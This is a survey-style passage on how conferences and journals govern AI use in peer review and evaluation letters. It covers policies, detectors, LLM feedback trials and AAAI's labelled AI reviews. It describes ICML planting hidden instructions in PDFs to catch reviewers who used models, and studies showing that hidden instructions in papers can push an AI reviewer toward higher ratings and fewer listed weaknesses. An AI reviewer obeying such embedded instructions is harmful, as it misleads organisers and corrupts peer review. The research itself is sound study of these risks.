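For *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl and colleagues looked up the rules for reviewers at 63 leading AI conferences and 48 medical journals in May 2026:

| Rule on reviewers' use of AI | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Some uses allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| Venue runs its own AI reviews | 1 | 1 |

Conferences that allow some uses of AI mostly allow help with language. Of the 18 medical journals that do so, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript. The ban protects the authors' confidentiality, but a reviewer can still give the AI a few notes and ask for a full report.

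A complete ban on AI, if everyone obeyed it, would remove every fault that AI causes, but also the help that AI gives to reviewers who write badly. Researchers disagree about whether a ban is worth losing that help, so ICML offered two policies in 2026. The strict policy banned reviewers from using language models at all. The permissive one let them use a model to understand the paper, find related work and polish the finished review, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or outline the review.

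Authors said whether they required the strict policy for their papers, reviewers said which policy they preferred, and the organisers matched them. Authors who required the strict policy also had to be willing to review under it. The organisers planned to compare the scores from the two groups and compensate for any systematic difference, which would correct a uniform shift in scores but not a narrowing of their range.

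*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML enforced the strict policy. The organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, where a model would read it but a person would not see it. The instruction was to include two phrases in the review, which the organisers had drawn at random from a list of 170,000. They found 795 reviews that broke the policy, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI.

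ICML deleted those reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the author reviewing in return for each paper's submission had broken the rule. Of the 506 reviewers, 51 had used AI in more than half of their reviews, and ICML removed them from the reviewer pool. A person checked every case, and the organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at one in 10,000.

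The trap is accurate but easy to avoid. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it may catch only careless reviewers who give the PDF to a model and paste in the answer, and that the method was public for almost the whole review period. They make no claim about the quality of the reviews they deleted, so the sanctions punished reviewers for breaking their promises, whether or not their scores were too high. An admissions office could not easily copy the method because it does not supply the material a professor uses to write a letter.

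### Whether detectors can enforce the rules

Many venues allow reviewers to polish their own text with AI but not to generate it. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether software can distinguish polished reviews from generated ones. They took 3,499 reviews written in 2017 or earlier and had several models polish them, expand their main points into new reviews, or review the same papers from scratch. Pangram, the best of the five detectors, wrongly labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-generated, but none of the untouched human reviews. GPTZero's figures were 3.4% and 1%.

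With an error rate of 3.1%, the detector's accusations become less reliable as fewer reviewers break the rule. Suppose that reviewers polish 400 reviews with AI, as the rules allow. The detector wrongly accuses about 12 of those reviewers. If another 200 reviews are fully generated and the detector catches nearly all of them, about 6% of its accusations are false. If only 20 are fully generated, the same 12 errors make up almost 40% of its accusations.

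Under a complete ban, flagging a polished review is no longer a mistake, but Pangram labelled about three-quarters of them as human. The newer detectors in *SnapJudge* (2026) flagged no human reviews and caught nearly all the AI-written ones, but they caught far fewer AI-written reviews when adjusted to flag no polished ones.

For inflation, a more basic problem is that detectors examine the text, not the judgement behind it. When a model expanded a human reviewer's main points, Pangram labelled 92.6% of the results as fully AI-generated. A reviewer who chose the score and the reasons therefore looks the same as one who let the model choose both. Saha and colleagues think Pangram's figure of 21% for ICLR 2026 may include many reviews whose main points came from a human. A reviewer who asks a chatbot for a score and then writes the comments by hand would escape detection.

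ICLR 2026 ended up using detectors more cautiously. In November 2025, it warned that reviewers who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own papers rejected. According to ICLR (2026), the organisers then ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The chairs treated a flag as one possible sign of a bad review, much like extreme brevity. Reviewers who repeatedly write low-quality reviews lose their place in the pool.

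This approach lets careful reviewers use AI without penalty and gives chairs a reason to recheck generous scores that have little support. It can't reveal compression, because a single score of 6 looks reasonable on its own even if the same reviewer or model gives a 6 to nearly everything.

### Disclosure

ICLR 2026 also required reviewers to disclose their use of AI. QIP's *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, for a quantum information conference, gives reviewers a field on the review form to describe the nature and extent of their AI use, which the programme committee can see. The committee would learn little from a yes or no about how much to subtract from a score, because a reviewer who took the score from a model may be two points too generous, while one who used it to correct some grammar may not be too generous at all.

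Disclosure is the most direct remedy for hidden AI use, but evaluators may have good reason not to disclose. Morgan quotes Jonathan Braman, a department chair at Henry Ford Health in Michigan, as saying that he will hold an AI-written letter against its writer and probably against the student too. A professor who has heard this will hesitate to disclose anything. If only conscientious professors disclose, their students will be at a disadvantage, and readers won't know about the AI use in the letters they most need to discount.

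### AI as critic

A model can also comment on an evaluation that a person has written. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised experiment with 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025. The researchers assigned about half of the reviews to receive feedback from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, and 18,946 received it. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system privately pointed out vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The researchers withheld the reviewer's scores from the system and instructed it not to comment on them.

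Of the reviewers who got feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Those who revised added 80 words on average. Two researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. They looked only at reviews by people who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the typical improvement was probably smaller.

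The scores hardly changed. Before the authors replied, 8.1% of the reviewers who got feedback changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and the average change did not differ significantly between the groups. Even if the extra 0.6% of reviewers had all raised their rating by two points, the overall average would have risen by only about 0.01.

Papers with at least one review in the feedback group had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for papers with none. That difference could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a rise of about three percentage points, which Russo Latona and colleagues found for papers with an AI-assisted review.

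Having a model give feedback only after the reviewer has reached a judgement is the best-tested way to get its help without letting it set the rating. But the experiment shows only that the feedback did not noticeably inflate scores. It was not designed to make lenient reviewers stricter or to spread out compressed scores, and most reviewers ignored the feedback.

The system's feedback also mostly addressed criticism. For example, it prompted reviewers who called a paper unoriginal to name the earlier work, which makes a negative comment more useful but also harder to write. A tool for recommendation letters would need to address praise, by prompting the writer to say what the student did to earn the word "exceptional", and nobody seems to have tested one.

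### Openly labelled AI reviews

The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence generated AI reviews itself in its 2026 round. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. A model examined each paper in five stages, including two in which it could run code to check for errors and one in which it could search for related work. It then criticised and revised its own draft. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

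The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so they could not directly raise a paper's average, and everyone could tell which review was the AI's and discount it. In a survey that drew 5,834 responses, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents rated the AI reviews as better than human ones at identifying technical errors, but more likely to overemphasize minor issues. Among reviewers and committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI had missed something a human would probably have caught. People chose whether to respond, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

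Only 13.8% of those reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. This is some reassurance about anchoring, but people often don't notice when they have been anchored. Every paper got an AI review, so the organisers had no control group to check whether the human scores had shifted. AAAI is keeping the arrangement for its 2027 conference, with one "non-decisional" AI review per paper. Withholding that review from a random tenth of the papers would show whether it shifts human scores.

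Authors can also try to manipulate an official AI reviewer by hiding instructions in their papers, as ICML did to catch its reviewers. Zhu and colleagues found that a general instruction to be positive had a modest effect on GPT-5-mini's ratings. Instructions aimed at particular fields of the review form had a much larger effect on both the rating and the weaknesses the model listed. Leaving out the rating, as AAAI did, limits the damage, but hidden instructions could still lead the model to say less about a paper's faults.

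### Forms that force a comparison

Writers of standardised letters all answer the same questions. The American Orthopaedic Association's version covers six areas of competence and includes numerical ratings, which Morgan describes as a way to combat grade inflation. He gives no figures on whether the ratings have stayed spread out. Numerical ratings alone offer little protection against inflation, as the inflated star ratings on the online labour market show. Morgan also warns that the form will lose its value if AI fills it in without real assessment.

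A rating form is less vulnerable to inflation if it also shows how the writer has used the scale before. Suppose a professor has placed 30 of her last 50 students in the "top tenth". A reader who can see that count knows that her top tenth is the top 60%. If a writer or a drafting tool inflates every rating by the same amount, readers can correct for it writer by writer. They still can't tell which of the 30 students are stronger. Programmes would also have to share one form, and Barron and colleagues complain that every doctoral programme in astronomy has its own rating scales.

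The astronomers would prefer a portfolio to letters. It would highlight one or two pieces of work, such as a poster or some code, and limit the supervisor's statement to perhaps 1,000 characters. A statement that short leaves little room for padding, and it doesn't rely on the writer's effort as a signal. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that the statements might have the same biases as letters and that committees would need time to judge the portfolios. Nobody has tested the proposal, and students can now use AI to produce the work too.

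Rankings can't inflate, because moving one candidate up moves another down. ICML has tested an unusual version in which authors rank their own papers. An algorithm then changes the review scores as little as possible to fit the author's order. Su and Su's *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* gives an example in which four papers have review scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranks the third above the second. The algorithm replaces the 7 and the 4 with their average, which gives 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

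In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 1,342 authors' rankings of their own papers, covering 2,592 submissions. Adjusting a single review score using these rankings brought it closer to the average of the paper's other reviews. The rankings also predicted citations. Of the 22 papers that gathered more than 150 citations within 16 months, 17 were their authors' first choice, while chance would produce at most about half. However, authors may promote their favourite papers more.

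The adjustment leaves the average of an author's scores unchanged, so it can't correct a uniform shift. In the example, it also gave two of the papers the same score. It helps more when reviewers use AI unevenly, because a weak paper with a generous AI-assisted review may score above a paper that its author considers better. ICML 2026 uses large disagreements between rankings and scores only to alert area chairs, who can look again or find another reviewer. For letters, a professor could rank all of her students who apply to the same programme, but this wouldn't help assess a student who is her only applicant.

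### Caps and comparison meetings

A cap on top grades stops the average grade from rising. In Chan and colleagues' model, a school would benefit if it could commit to honest grading, and a cap is one way to make that commitment. But a fixed cap can't adjust to how many students are good. In the earlier example, half of the students were good in strong years and a quarter in weak ones. Limiting As to a quarter of students would make grades accurate in weak years but deny As to half of the good students in strong years. A cap on grades also doesn't stop praise from inflating in the comments.

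Models do not always follow a cap. In Rilke and Sliwka's tests, GPT-5-mini ignored one when it rated chief executives but roughly kept to it when it rated five job applications side by side. An institution that wants a model to distinguish between candidates should therefore have it rate several at once.

Meetings where managers compare ratings can correct for one manager who is more lenient than the rest, but not for leniency they all share. These meetings also work badly if managers judge one another's staff from polished AI drafts. Bringing the original notes would help, because thin notes would show how little a manager had seen. No published study appears to have tested caps or meetings as remedies for AI-drafted evaluations.

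### What a single writer can do

A writer can settle the rating before opening the drafting tool, so that the model cannot influence it. ICML's permissive policy suggests a similar routine. The reviewer reads the paper, with a model's help on difficult concepts if needed, then stops using the model and writes down the strengths, the weaknesses, an overall judgement and three reasons for it. After that, the reviewer uses the model only to polish the text.

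ICLR has turned the idea into a rule for 2027. Reviewers first submit a report written without AI, and the authors never see that report. If the final review differs substantially from it, the organisers may treat the difference as misrepresentation and reject the reviewer's own papers. Reviewers who honestly change their minds may therefore look dishonest, or may stick to a mistaken first opinion to avoid the penalty.

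The ICLR 2025 experiment gives this practice some indirect support, because scores did not change when reviewers used the model after making their judgement. No one seems to have tested the practice on letters or performance reviews.

Giving the model specific evidence, including weaknesses, leaves it fewer gaps to fill with praise. This approach is also untested, though ChatGPT did fill the gaps with praise when it wrote letters from only a name and an award. The writer has to check that the draft keeps the weaknesses, since the model can easily turn a missed deadline into a skill that the employee "continues to build".

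Saha and colleagues ran the closest test of asking a model to add nothing. They found that attaching the paper, failing to tell the model to preserve the content, and setting a word limit longer than the draft all lead models to add new content when polishing a review. Models tend to treat the limit as a target. When the researchers had models expand a reviewer's main points with the paper attached, the average length rose from 163 words to 679.

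For a letter, this suggests giving the model only the draft and telling it to add no claims or praise and not to exceed the draft's length. The study measured new content of any kind, so it can't show how much praise these instructions would prevent. Asking the model to be severe is a poor substitute, since that led GPT-5-mini to give most papers the same score in Zhu and colleagues' test.
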